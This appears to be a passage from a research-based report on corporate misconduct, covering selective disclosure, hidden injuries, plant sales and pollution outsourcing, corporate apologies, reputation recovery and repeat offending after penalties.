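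By contrast, the unused pay plans of earlier decades helped chief executives avoid stronger reforms. The difference may be that, after 2004, anyone who read a company's quarterly report could see whether it had done what it promised. Staff may know this without reading the report, but they need to be able to object safely.

### Signs that a reform has substance

A reform's budget is the easiest part for outsiders to check. A tiny budget is a bad sign, since an ethics office with two employees can't do much in a company of 50,000. But a large budget is only weak evidence that the reform works. Langevoort's *Cultures of Compliance* quotes a compliance officer who admitted not knowing whether the company's programme was effective, only that "we have a program in size". The money can also pay for publicity, like the good deeds that companies advertise after boycotts.

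Asking who can stop work is more revealing. Delaying a product or suspending a sales campaign costs the company money, so managers won't lightly give a safety or compliance officer the authority to do it. It also matters whether anyone has used that authority and what happened to them afterwards. If nobody has, the company may have had no serious problems, or its staff may be afraid to act. The officer should also be able to appeal to directors whom the chief executive doesn't control.

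The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditor has to check. Wells Fargo's reviewers had to examine whether its improvements worked, and the regulator then made its own judgment. If a company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor checks only that the right documents exist, the auditor can certify a policy that has no effect.

The most direct evidence is a measurement of the harm the reform was supposed to prevent. After a fake-accounts scandal, an independent auditor could contact a random sample of 3,000 customers with new accounts and ask whether they had requested them. If all 3,000 said yes, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about one new account in 1,000 was unauthorised. A bank that opened 2 million accounts a year could still have almost 2,000 fake ones among them.

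## Whether scrutiny moves misconduct out of view

A company can escape criticism without doing less harm. Suppose activists attack a chemical company over a plant that releases 100 tons of a toxic solvent a year. The company could leave some releases out of its records, publish figures on water use and recycling but not on solvents, or stop publishing environmental figures altogether. It could also buy the chemical from a supplier that pollutes just as much, or sell the plant to a firm that nobody is watching and that would release the same amount.

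Scrutiny gives companies a reason to move misconduct out of view, but it can also make doing so riskier. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether outsiders can check the harm itself or only what the company says about it.

### Choosing which figures to publish

Selective disclosure means publishing figures about minor harms while withholding those about serious ones. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured it at 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates how much environmental damage companies cause, to calculate

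selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators published − share of damage those indicators cover

An earlier manuscript by Marquis and Toffel gives the example of a railway that publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81%. If those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage, its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. The company looks open even though the five pollutants it leaves out cause nearly half the damage.

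More damaging companies disclosed less selectively. A company one standard deviation more damaging than average scored about 0.10 lower on selective disclosure, nearly half a standard deviation. The difference was larger in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties, where critics can more easily expose a misleading report. Neither condition had a detectable effect on companies in general, so scrutiny seems to restrain mainly the companies that critics already have reason to watch.

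The measure has some weaknesses. Trucost estimated damage from a company's revenue in each industry, so a company can rank as more damaging because of its line of business, even if its plants are no dirtier than its competitors'. A steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a low score because those emissions cause most of its damage. A company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything. Leaving out the silent companies hardly changed the results, but a company that switched from selective disclosure to silence would appear to have improved.

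### Injuries that employers don't report

Companies also keep information from regulators. Since 2015, employers in Michigan have had to tell the workplace safety regulator within 24 hours when a work injury puts someone in hospital overnight. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) compared these reports with records from all 134 of the state's hospitals. Together, the two sources identified 2,887 workers hospitalised between 2016 and 2018. Employers had reported 1,260 of them, or 43.6%.

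The true reporting rate is probably lower, because the total leaves out workers who appear in neither source. Of the 2,238 workers in the hospital records, employers had reported only 611, or 27%. That 27% is the better estimate if hospitals were equally likely to identify an injured worker whether or not the employer had reported the injury.

Many employers may have misunderstood the rule rather than hidden injuries, because employers also sent in 257 reports that it didn't require, including some about heart attacks and car crashes. Companies with ten or fewer employees were the least likely to comply and those with at least 250 were the most likely, even though large companies usually have more reputation to protect. The study therefore shows how incomplete employers' own records can be, but it doesn't show that fear of publicity was the cause.

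Under-reporting matters because an injury often points to a hazard that could hurt someone else. Inspectors visited 465 of the workplaces, including some whose employers had reported the injury, and found that 53% had not yet corrected the hazard.

### Selling the polluting plant

A company can remove pollution from its record by selling the plant responsible. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 deals between 2000 and 2020 involving 1,105 American industrial plants. Criticism or a fine over an environmental incident nearly doubled the chance that a company would sell a polluting plant that year or the next, raising it by 1.3 percentage points. Incidents over social or governance issues had no such effect. Environmental incidents also didn't lead companies to sell non-polluting assets, so general financial trouble is an unlikely explanation.

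The buyers tended to face less pressure than the sellers. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be privately owned, 5.1 points more likely to have no environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating, and 4.8 points more likely to have had no recent environmental incident. These differences are modest, so many plants must have gone to owners under similar pressure.

Pollution at the sold plants did not fall relative to similar plants that stayed with their owners. The sellers' and buyers' other plants didn't become cleaner either, so sellers weren't simply concentrating on plants they could clean up. Duchin and colleagues calculate that they could have detected a change of 2 to 3% of a standard deviation. But a change that small could still be a considerable fraction of a typical plant's emissions, because a few plants pollute so heavily that the average release of a chemical is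 35 times the median.

The sellers still benefited. Their environmental ratings rose by 27% of a standard deviation, and they were about 12 percentage points more likely to tell investors that their environmental performance was improving. They also faced fewer EPA enforcement actions, though a company with fewer polluting plants gives the agency less to act on.

Many sellers could still get products from the plants they sold, because the buyers were often their suppliers, customers or joint venture partners. In 2015, for example, Sumitomo Rubber bought Goodyear Dunlop Tires North America from its joint venture partner, Goodyear.

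These sales could still reduce pollution in the long run if polluting plants sell at a discount, because companies would then have less reason to build them. Duchin and colleagues found signs of such a discount: buyers of the dirtiest plants gained roughly $400 million more in market value than the sellers when the deals were announced. But the sold plants survived as long as other plants, and the sellers didn't build or buy cleaner replacements.

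### Suppliers and days when nobody visits

Companies can also move pollution to a supplier without selling anything. In *ESG investing and pollution outsourcing*, Yan, Zhang and Li (2026) examined companies around the world between 2006 and 2019. Those under strong pressure from ESG investors had lower direct emissions, but the combined emissions of the companies and their suppliers didn't change. Suppose a company cuts its own emissions from 100 tons to 80 while its suppliers' rise from 150 to 170. It can report a 20% cut, although the total is still 250.

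Yan and colleagues found suggestive evidence that companies shifted less pollution when investors could help them adopt cleaner technology or could monitor the companies' suppliers directly. In some cases the effect reversed. Investor pressure may therefore work better when it covers the supply chain and investors help make real cuts in pollution cheaper.

The outsourcing may eventually cost shareholders money. *Outsourcing Climate Change*, by Dai, Duan and colleagues, combined data on companies' carbon emissions and imports, and found that many companies outsourced emissions to foreign suppliers instead of investing in cuts. This improved short-term profits but lowered the companies' value and made it more expensive for them to raise money from shareholders. Dai and colleagues attribute the practice partly to managers putting their own interests ahead of shareholders'.

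Some companies clean up only while someone is watching. Wei, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, used daily satellite data to measure pollution at Chinese factories when investors visited. According to *Under the Spotlight*, another version of the paper, the sample covers 30,948 visits to 2,366 sites between 2012 and 2019. Pollution fell temporarily during the visits because the factories ran their pollution controls harder, not because they stopped production. The same equipment could evidently have reduced pollution on other days too. Volkswagen's software similarly ran its cars' emissions controls harder when it detected an emissions test.

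The effect was especially strong at well-governed companies, so a good governance rating is no guarantee that visitors see a normal day.

### Good deeds for a national audience

Heese and colleagues found that recorded violations rose after local newspapers closed. *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* examines what happened to companies' social responsibility scores when newspapers closed, merged or stopped printing daily. It covers 3,441 listed American companies from 1996 to 2014, some headquartered in the 76 counties that lost a daily newspaper in one of these ways. The scores, from MSCI, are the number of a company's responsible practices ("strengths") minus the number of its irresponsible ones ("concerns").

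Once fewer reporters were watching, the scores rose by an average of 0.35 points relative to companies elsewhere, though one might expect them to fall. The change depended on how much attention companies still received. The study's estimates imply that scores rose by about 0.66 points at companies with national newspaper coverage one standard deviation above average, and fell by about 0.10 points at companies with coverage one standard deviation below. Attention from financial analysts made a similar difference.

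The researchers also interviewed 20 executives. One said that after local coverage disappeared, the company had to invest more in sustainability reports and national initiatives because otherwise "no one important was paying attention."

Almost all of the average rise came from added strengths, which increased by 0.34 points, while a fall in concerns contributed only about 0.01 points. Companies were doing more to earn praise but had hardly reduced the conduct that drew criticism. That conduct may even have increased, since MSCI could have heard about less of it once local reporters had gone. Companies also issued more press releases about their good works, so some of the new strengths may reflect better publicity.

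### Telling a reduction from concealment

The most reliable evidence that misconduct has fallen comes from sources the company doesn't control. The Michigan hospitals had no reason to protect an employer's safety record, and the factories in China couldn't choose which days a satellite measured their emissions.

When a company sells a plant, researchers need to keep tracking it under its new owner. Suppose a company has three plants that emit 300, 100 and 100 tons. By selling the first, it can report a 60% fall in emissions, even though all three plants pollute as much as before. Comparing the same three plants before and after the sale would show no change. Similarly, when a company outsources work, the comparison has to include its suppliers.

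Counts of violations are hard to interpret because the chance of detection changes. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that OSHA's press releases led more employees to report their employers. The extra tips led to more inspections and detected violations, but fewer injuries. Someone who counted only violations would conclude that publicity had made workplaces more dangerous.

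Legal changes can have a similar effect. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the number of record-keeping violations OSHA cited fluctuated over 15 years. OSHA staff attributed this largely to a 2012 court decision that limited how far back the agency could cite violations, and to a 2015 expansion of the rules on reporting severe injuries. We can't tell from either change whether employers were keeping better records.

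Another test is to compare harms that are easy to hide with those that are hard to hide. *Filing Not Found*, a research project on unreported injuries, proposes to classify injuries by how easily they can be hidden. If a company's recorded sprains fall by half after a scandal while amputations stay the same, it may have stopped recording sprains. If both fall by half, a real improvement is more likely. The comparison isn't conclusive, because better lifting equipment could reduce sprains without reducing amputations.

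### When candour costs more than silence

Companies that admit to problems can attract more criticism than those that keep quiet. Suppose two companies each have ten safety failures a year. One publishes all ten, while the other publishes none and reporters discover two. A newspaper that ranks them by known failures will call the first company five times as dangerous. This disclosure penalty gives companies a reason to stop publishing problems and to stop looking for them.

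Let D be the cost of admitting a failure, S the cost if outsiders discover that the company hid it, and p the chance that they do. Candour is cheaper than silence if

D < p × S

If admitting a failure costs a company $6 million and being caught hiding it costs $20 million, admitting it is cheaper on average only when the chance of discovery is above 30%. This fits the finding that the most damaging companies disclose less selectively where there are many critics who can speak freely.

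There is little direct evidence on the size of the penalty, but workplace injuries give some idea of it. According to National Nurses United's *OSHA's new severe injury reporting requirement*, OSHA carried out inspections after about a third of employers' injury reports, and after 58% of those about amputations. An employer that reports an injury therefore takes a considerable risk of an inspection it might have avoided by not reporting.

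The same figures show that regulators can reward candour. In most cases OSHA took a more cooperative approach, on the principle that employers who engage with the agency are more likely to prevent further injuries. National Nurses United, a union, objects that this is too friendly to management and that much of the evidence for it is anecdotal. Leniency does lower D. If admitting the failure in the example cost $2 million instead of $6 million, admitting it would be cheaper than hiding it whenever the chance of discovery was above 10%.

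Investors sometimes punish misleading claims. Du (2015), in *How the Market Values Greenwashing*, found that Chinese companies' share prices tended to do worse when the companies had advertised environmental practices that they didn't follow. That makes honesty more attractive than a false claim, but a company can also avoid the penalty by making no claims. For a company to be better off admitting a failure than staying silent, critics also have to treat it less harshly than one they catch hiding a failure. If they treat both equally harshly, the company is better off staying silent unless discovery is certain.

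## Corporate apologies and how quickly reputations recover

Companies that admit a failure often apologise for it, hoping people will treat them more gently. But in an experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers, apologies without compensation brought no lasting gain in sales. In other experiments, investors preferred companies that denied financial misconduct to those that apologised for it. Trust takes from days to years to return, depending on the audience. A quick recovery can weaken or strengthen deterrence, depending on whether the company had to improve its conduct to recover.

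### Matching the response to the blame

The communication researcher Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory to help managers decide what to say in a crisis. It starts from the observation that people look for someone to blame when something bad and unexpected happens. The more they blame the company, the angrier they become and the less willing they are to buy from it.

Coombs groups crises by how much blame they usually attract. People blame a company very little for a natural disaster or a false rumour, slightly more for a technical fault, and most for human error or deliberate misconduct. A similar past crisis, or a record of treating people badly, adds to the blame. An accident at a repeat offender can therefore do as much reputational damage as misconduct at a company with a clean record.

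Managers' main options are to deny that the company was involved, diminish the crisis by arguing that the harm was small or beyond their control, or rebuild trust with compensation or a full apology. They can also bolster any of these by reminding people of the company's past good deeds. Coombs recommends accepting more responsibility as the blame rises, so a company guilty of misconduct should apologise and compensate its victims. After a genuine accident, a full apology costs more than an explanation and protects the company's reputation no better. It can also make people suspect the accident was worse than they had thought.

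In most of the experiments behind the theory, participants read a short account of a crisis and the company's response, then rate the company's reputation, their own anger and their willingness to buy its products. These ratings capture first impressions, not later purchases. By these measures, an apology succeeds if opinions improve, whether or not the company fixes anything. Page (2018), in *Measuring a World in Crisis*, argues that research on reputation repair in general has concentrated on symbolic strategies.

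### Late rides at Uber

Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, measured how customers behaved after an apology. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time. In 2017, in six large markets, they identified Uber riders whose trips were among the latest 5% in their city, which usually meant arriving at least 10 to 15 minutes after the estimated time.

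An hour after a late ride, Uber sent riders one of three apologies or no apology. In the first, Uber only expressed regret for the delay. In the second, it admitted that its estimate was wrong, and in the third, it promised to do better. Half of the riders also got a $5 coupon. Halperin and colleagues tracked all the riders' spending for the next 84 days.

A basic apology with a coupon raised riders' spending by about 1.5% over the first week, after subtracting the coupon's cost. A coupon alone had the same effect. An apology alone had no detectable effect at first, but by day 84 those riders were spending about 1% less than riders who had received nothing. When the coupon came with an apology that included a promise to do better, its benefit had disappeared by day 84. In a separate analysis, very late rides had reduced later spending by 5 to 10%, so the coupon recovered only part of the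 loss.

The coupon's advantage is also less clear than these percentages suggest. In the first week, riders who received only an apology spent a simple average of $45.75, and those who also received a coupon spent $45.65. The coupon shows an advantage in spending only when Halperin and colleagues compare percentage changes and adjust for differences such as how much riders had used Uber before. Slightly more riders took another trip that week if they received both (67.9%) than if they received an apology alone (67.2%). Riders opened only about 30% of the emails, so the experiment may understate an apology's effect on people who read it.

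Among riders who had a third late trip, those who received another apology with a coupon spent less than those Uber had stopped apologising to after the second. Halperin and colleagues think customers hear an apology as a promise and so hold the company to a higher standard afterwards.

They explain the importance of cost with a model in which customers don't know whether a firm is reliable. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. If 80% of reliable firms apologise after a failure, but only 20% of unreliable ones do, an apology raises that chance to

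(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If customers think there is a 50% chance that a firm is reliable, a free apology won't change that estimate, because unreliable firms will apologise just as often as reliable ones. A costly apology can let customers tell the two apart, because a reliable firm expects to keep its customers for longer and so gains more from apologising.

In an experiment at Via, another ride service, an apology alone also had no significant effect, and a coupon after a bad ride also raised spending. But the coupon helped after late pickups, not late arrivals. On an auction website, by contrast, apologies alone improved unhappy customers' ratings of sellers more than offers of money did. Changing a rating costs the customer nothing, and the sellers offered money only in exchange for a better rating, which may have looked like a bribe.

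These customers had all received poor service, but no one had deceived them. Someone who learns that a company lied also has to decide whether to believe its apology.

### Apologising for fraud

Ohlrogge, Hardies and Claeys (2023), in *Investor reactions to apologies for financial misconduct*, found that investors were less willing to invest in a company that apologised for alleged misconduct than in one that denied it. The apology led investors to hold managers more responsible, consider them less credible and expect more lawsuits. It didn't help if the company had disclosed the misconduct itself.

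Denial may seem effective in experiments only because they end before the truth comes out. *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication* (Coombs, Holladay and Claeys, 2016) criticises studies of denial for leaving out later findings that the company was responsible. Ohlrogge and colleagues addressed this in their third experiment by giving some participants evidence that the allegations were true. Even then, investors didn't respond better to an apology than to a denial. This is a problem for Coombs's advice, at least for investors. Customers might react differently, because they don't have to pay for the lawsuits that an admission encourages.

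Evidence from real share prices is less consistent. *Sorry Doesn't Cut It, or Does It?* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2023) studied apologies for major chemical disasters between 1985 and 2017 and found no significant share-price reaction on average, though investors did react to some types of apology.

How an apology is delivered also seems to matter. Kennesaw State University's *Marketing Professor Finds Saying “I’m Sorry” Can Move Stocks* (2025) describes a study of 224 corporate apologies in which share prices fell less when the chief executive said "I apologize" rather than "we apologize". *Saving face?* (2015) found that share prices did worse, for up to three months, when the person apologising showed inappropriate facial expressions. Neither the pronoun nor the expression shows investors what the company has fixed, but both may be informative, because an executive who expects more bad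 news may find it harder to take personal responsibility or look sorry.

### Whether an apology replaces reform

An apology can give reporters an ending to the story and let managers delay expensive changes until interest has faded. Interest can also fade quickly without an apology. The Strategic Management Society summarises research by Han, Pollock and Paruchuri on press coverage of 224 data breaches in the two weeks after their disclosure. The society advises a company with a good reputation and a small breach to say nothing, because attention is likely to fade. A manager who expects this has little reason to pay for reform.

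On the other hand, an admission can make it harder for a company to go back to its old ways. Employees can quote it, reporters can check it, and nobody can plead ignorance the next time. The reaction of Uber's riders to a third apology fits this account. So does investors' fear of lawsuits, because an insincere company would be less willing to make an admission that exposes it to legal claims. *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011) reports a similar view from a researcher commenting on the media company News Corp. The researcher thought amends work best when the company offers them voluntarily and people see them as remorse rather than a payoff.

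None of these studies measured whether the companies reformed. Simply comparing companies that confess with companies that don't would be misleading, because the two groups differ to begin with. The Darden School of Business describes research on companies that had probably backdated stock options, which means pretending to have granted them on a day when the share price was lower. Only 11 to 16% of these companies corrected their accounts. Those that did tended to be larger, with more independent boards and with finance chiefs who had not taken part in the backdating. Such companies might offend less often in future even if confessing had no effect.

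To distinguish between the two accounts, researchers would need to follow companies that had committed similar offences for perhaps five years. They would record what each company said, what it spent on prevention and how much harm it did afterwards, using figures from inspectors or hospitals rather than the company. If apologies mainly gain companies time, press coverage should drop after an apology while the harm continues. If apologies commit companies to change, harm should fall further at those that apologised, especially those that made specific promises with deadlines. Companies that broke such promises should also face heavier penalties for the next offence.

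The comparison would be stronger if something other than the managers' character influenced who apologised. Halperin and colleagues cite a study by Ho and Liu of laws on apologies in medical malpractice cases. A law that stopped courts from using a company's apology against it could provide a similar test, because some companies that would otherwise have kept quiet would apologise.

### What companies spend on repair

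After a scandal, companies do much more than apologise. In *Reputation Repair After a Serious Restatement*, Chakravarthy, DeHaan and Rajgopal (2014) studied 94 companies that had to correct their accounts after intentional misreporting. They searched press releases for actions that might rebuild trust, and compared these companies with similar ones that had not misreported.

In the year after correcting their accounts, the 94 companies announced 898 actions to repair their reputations, according to Andrews (2014), in *Ed deHaan*. The companies had deceived investors and lenders, but 51% of the announcements concerned local communities (216), customers (189) or employees (54). Announcements for both kinds of audience raised the share price, by about 2% on average. Investors also reacted more strongly to the profits reported by the companies that had done the most, which suggests that they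 found the figures more believable.

Companies made nearly ten announcements each, so those gains accumulate. Andrews puts the usual reputational loss from an accounting scandal at about 27% of the share price. A $100 share would fall to $73, and ten increases of 2% each would bring it back to about $89. This is only an illustration, because companies may make announcements when their prospects are already improving.

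In *Post-Restatement Rebuilding Actions*, Posner cites a newspaper's account of the same research, according to which the companies that did the most had "more or less restored their reputations" after a year. The study excluded bankruptcies, so it doesn't cover companies that never recovered.

Posner reports that companies most often chose cheap actions, such as donations and longer warranties. Expensive ones, such as share buybacks and special dividends, were the rarest and raised the share price most, by more than 3%, as we would expect if costly gestures are more convincing. But Westphal and Zajac found that investors have also rewarded buyback plans that companies largely failed to carry out, so a higher share price doesn't show that the company kept its word.

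In *Hacking Corporate Reputations* (2024), Akey, Lewellen and colleagues followed companies after 287 data breaches and about 2,700 other damaging news events, such as pollution and labour scandals. Breaches are useful for research because thieves can get into well-run companies too, and stolen records usually reveal little about a company's products. Breached companies gave about $0.7 million to $1.5 million more to charity each year than unaffected companies in the same industry. They also mentioned computer security more often in their annual reports, and raised wages if the breach had exposed employees' records.

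The companies therefore directed some of their efforts at the people they had harmed and at the cause of the problem. The response to other scandals is less reassuring. Charitable giving rose by about $1 million to $1.85 million a year, and social responsibility ratings rose by roughly half a standard deviation. But setting up a charitable foundation can itself raise a company's rating, so a company could score better after a child labour scandal without changing anything in its factories.

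### How long each audience remembers

Some audiences forgive much faster than others. The table gives durations from studies of several kinds of misconduct and misfortune, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

| Audience | What researchers measured | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | Tone of posts after a scandal | About 5 days |
| Job-seekers | Clicks on the company's job adverts after a scandal | About 4 months |
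| Investors | Response to reported profits after a serious restatement | Nearly 3 years |
| Consumers | Strength of the company's brands after a data breach | Up to 4 years |
| Banks | Extra interest after false accounts | At least 6 years |

Akey and colleagues, the source of the Twitter figures, found that consumers rated a company's brands about 5.6% lower in the first two years after a breach. After other scandals, slightly more customers than usual stopped buying for up to four years. Gadgil and Sockin's data on job-seekers are the best guide to how long staff opinion takes to recover, though existing employees may stay disillusioned for longer than job-seekers. Public trust in a whole industry can take even longer to return. Opinion of the chemical industry was still poor in 1990, more than five years after the Bhopal disaster.

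Share prices are hard to interpret. Marciukaityte and colleagues found that companies accused of fraud kept pace with their peers in the long run, but this means only that their shares stopped falling behind. A share that drops by 30% and then rises with the market never makes up the loss.

Akey and colleagues report that companies' market value, relative to the book value of their assets, stayed lower for up to five years after a breach or scandal, but their estimates suggest a faster recovery from breaches. After a breach, the ratio was 0.49 lower over the first two years and 0.27 lower over the first four, which means it was only about 0.05 lower on average in the third and fourth years. After other scandals, the same calculation shows a much slower recovery, with the ratio 0.21 lower in the first two years and 0.15 lower in the next two. These figures are rough because each comes from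 a separate regression.

Investors' trust in a company's accounts can recover separately from the share price. Researchers measure this trust by how far the price moves when profits are better or worse than expected. If an unexpected extra dollar of profit per share used to raise the price by $3 but now raises it by $1, investors are giving less weight to the profits the company reports.

*The Information Content of Earnings Following Restatements* found that investors' trust in a company's reported earnings typically returned within four quarters of a restatement. Cheng, Chen and Lo, in *Is the decline in the information content of earnings following restatements temporary?*, found that it took close to three years to return after serious restatements but only one quarter after others. An average across both kinds would understate how long trust takes to return after serious restatements.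 The decline also lasted longer at companies that didn't act promptly to make their reporting more credible, so investors seem to notice some reforms.

Banks are the least forgiving of corporate misconduct. In *How Does Financial Misreporting Impact Borrower Reputation?*, Chava, Huang and Johnson (2019) found that deliberate misreporting raised a borrower's spread, the interest it pays above a benchmark rate, by 20 to 86%. For a company that used to pay 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark on a $100 million loan, that would add between $300,000 and $1.29 million a year in interest.

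*The Dynamics of Borrower Reputation Following Financial Misreporting* found that about 88% of the misreporting companies it studied took at least one step to repair their reputation, such as replacing the finance chief or fixing weak controls. Even companies that took several steps kept paying more to borrow for at least six years, with no sign that the extra cost was falling. The worst offenders may have taken the most steps, which would make repair look less useful than it was.

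### Forgetting and earned trust

The longer distrust lasts, the larger the reputational loss. Suppose distrust costs a company $20 million a year. Ignoring interest, the total is $120 million if distrust lasts six years, but only $10 million if people forget after six months. With a 20% chance of exposure, faster forgetting cuts the expected reputational cost of misconduct from $24 million to $2 million, which makes many more offences profitable.

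When customers forget a scandal, the company also loses its reward for reform. If they return after six months whatever it does, it gains nothing by spending money on prevention. Griffith University's *When scandal doesn't hurt enough* reports that investors in the Japanese stock market tend to treat a one-off scandal as an exception, which may weaken executives' incentive to improve governance after a first scandal.

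Now suppose trust returns after one year if an independent inspector confirms that the company has fixed the problem, and after six years if not. Reform then saves the company $100 million in lost business, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. As in Klein and Leffler's model, the regained trust also gives the company something to lose if it offends again.

Earned recovery gives companies that have been caught more reason to change, but it also lowers the cost of a first offence, so companies that have not yet been caught have less to fear. If the reform costs $30 million, exposure costs the company $50 million in total instead of $120 million. A larger fine for the original offence could make up the difference without removing the reward for reform.

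If banks charge a company more interest for six years after it falsifies its accounts, whatever it does in that time, the penalty may deter other companies but gives that one no reason to improve. The evidence on whether banks do this conflicts. The thesis *Two Essays in Corporate Finance* found that interest returned to normal within three years at companies that promptly replaced the people or firms that might have been involved in the misreporting. Many companies had not replaced them and kept paying more.

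## How often sanctioned firms offend again

A company's later record is the most direct test of whether a penalty changed its behaviour. The penalty against Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, looks like a clear failure. One of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. *The Cost of Doing Business* (Lund and Sarin, 2020) describes what followed. A jury convicted the company in 2016. The court imposed the maximum fine of $3 million and five years' probation with an outside monitor, and ordered PG&E to pay for advertisements about its crimes. Less than two years after the sentence, PG&E's power lines caused the deadliest wildfire in California's history, which killed 86 people.

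PG&E's customers could hardly switch to another utility, so they had little power to punish the company. The fire also started on a different network from the explosion, so the company could have repaired every pipeline and still caused the fire.

### What counts as a repeat

Estimates of how many companies offend again run from about 12% to 100%, mostly because researchers count different things. The broadest count, by Burns and colleagues, includes penalties from many courts and agencies, as described in *Exploring corporate violations through public data* (Oberheim, Davies and colleagues, 2025). Lund and Sarin's *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2021) and Shirley's *Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct* (2023) both use a registry of federal prosecutions, but Shirley leaves out foreign companies. An older study of 535 announcements of corporate crime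 counted accusations.

| Research | Companies | What counts as a repeat | Share that repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | 50 of the largest US companies | Another penalty of any kind within five years | 100% |
| Study of 535 announcements | Companies accused of crimes in the 1970s | Another accusation in the 1980s | 51% |
| Lund and Sarin | 272 listed companies prosecuted between 2001 and 2018 | Another prosecution in that period, over different misconduct | 19% |
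| Shirley | About 184 listed US companies that settled prosecutions in the same years | Another settlement in that period | 12% |

The two lowest figures would probably be higher if researchers had followed every company for longer, since a company first prosecuted in 2017 had hardly any time to reoffend. Other problems make the figures too high. Shirley estimates that two to four years usually pass between the end of the misconduct and the punishment, so a second prosecution can be for misconduct that happened before the first prosecution.

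Lund and Sarin cite the bank HSBC, which settled three American criminal cases between 2012 and 2019, over laundering money for drug cartels, currency fraud and helping clients evade tax. They conclude that the earlier penalties did not deter the later misconduct. But the settlement dates alone don't show that the bank committed the second and third offences after settling the first case.

### Why large companies accumulate offences

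A few companies commit a large share of recorded violations. In a 1980 study, Clinard and Yeager examined 582 large American companies and found that 38 accounted for 52% of the violations authorities charged over two years. They counted every violation, whether or not the company had already paid a penalty for an earlier one.

*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies with at least five years of data, and several showed a similar concentration of offences in a small share of firms. Among 567 Dutch companies that handle dangerous chemicals, 11% committed 34% of the 11,079 violations that inspectors found between 2007 and 2021. Another study covered alleged accounting fraud, bribery, environmental offences and unfair competition at 3,385 American companies between 1996 and 2013. Nearly 85% had no or almost no alleged offences,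 while 2.9% had many, though fewer as time went on.

Some concentration of violations would arise by chance. Suppose 1,000 equally careful companies average one violation each, and violations occur at random. About 368 companies will have none, another 368 will have one, and the remaining 264 will account for 63% of all violations, although they are no less careful than the rest. But chance can't explain the Dutch figures, in which the 63 companies with the most violations averaged about 59 each, compared with about 20 for the whole group.

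Company size explains more. If each plant has a 2% chance of a violation in a given year, a company with 200 plants has a 98% chance of at least one. A company with a single plant and a 5% chance has a higher violation rate per plant, but will have a clean record in 19 years out of 20. Kluin and colleagues describe research on paper, oil and steel companies in which those with more facilities had more violations but a lower rate of offending. So it is unsurprising that all 50 of the giant companies in the table were repeat offenders, and we can infer little from this about how carefully they run each site.

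Large companies may also find it harder to control what their subsidiaries do. In an Australian study of 33 corporate groups, most offences took place at subsidiaries.

### Smaller fines relative to size

In Lund and Sarin's data, repeat offenders paid an average of $256 million per case, compared with $122 million for companies prosecuted once. But the repeat offenders were so much larger that their fines came to only 0.22% of their assets, compared with 16.84% for the others. Their fines for second and later offences were also smaller, relative to assets or revenue, than their fines for the first. A fine of about 16% of assets would have cost Volkswagen $81 billion, and Lund and Sarin suspect that legal and political limits stop prosecutors from fining giant companies in proportion to their size.

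The gap between 0.22% and 16.84% probably exaggerates the leniency. A $5 million fine is half the assets of a company that owns $10 million, so a few very small companies can greatly raise the average. A fine also deters if it is large relative to the expected gain from the offence, whatever the company's size. Lund and Sarin argue that larger companies usually do more harm when they offend, which is a good reason to fine them more, but they didn't measure the harm or the gain in each case.

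The share of prosecutions involving repeat offenders rose from 7% in 2010 to 28% in 2011 and 50% in 2015. Some increase was inevitable, because in the first years of the data few companies had an earlier case to count. Lund and Sarin argue that this would not produce such a sudden jump. However, prosecutors had turned their attention to banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and banks and similar firms paid nearly $7 billion of the $9 billion in corporate penalties in 2015. Large banks tend to accumulate cases, so part of the increase may reflect whom prosecutors chose to pursue.

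### Whether the sanction made a difference

Even a perfect count of repeat offenders would not show whether sanctions work, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have done without them. Suppose 19% of sanctioned companies offend again. The sanctions helped if 40% would otherwise have done so, and did harm if only 10% would have. Companies that were never sanctioned are an unreliable comparison because they probably differed from the start. Inspectors also return to places where they have found violations, which gives them a chance to find more. Johnson's study of OSHA press releases used a nearly random comparison but still left the effect on the publicised workplaces uncertain.

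Researchers can instead compare each company with its own past. In one study that Kluin and colleagues review, companies with more safety violations than others also tended to have more later. But within individual companies, violations were associated with fewer offences in later years. The penalties may have worked, or the companies may have returned to their usual number of violations after an unusually bad year.

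Simpson and Koper tried to separate the effect of punishment from other influences at 38 American companies charged with serious antitrust offences (illegal restraints on competition) between 1928 and 1981. They counted each new charge against a company as a repeat offence, and took account of economic conditions and changes in the law. Guilty verdicts, and a change in the law that made the offences felonies, seemed to reduce repeat offences, but these results were not robust, and the characteristics of a company's industry mattered much more. Other studies in the review found that sanctions made little difference to later environmental offences.

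Shirley compares companies that pleaded guilty with companies that avoided conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement or a similar deal. All of them had faced federal prosecutors, so the comparison is fairer than one between offenders and companies with clean records. After a deferred prosecution, companies were less likely to face another federal prosecution, but Shirley found no such drop after guilty pleas. Companies with deferred prosecutions were also less likely than convicted companies to face action by the securities regulator over their accounts, but they became more likely to break federal, state and local regulations.

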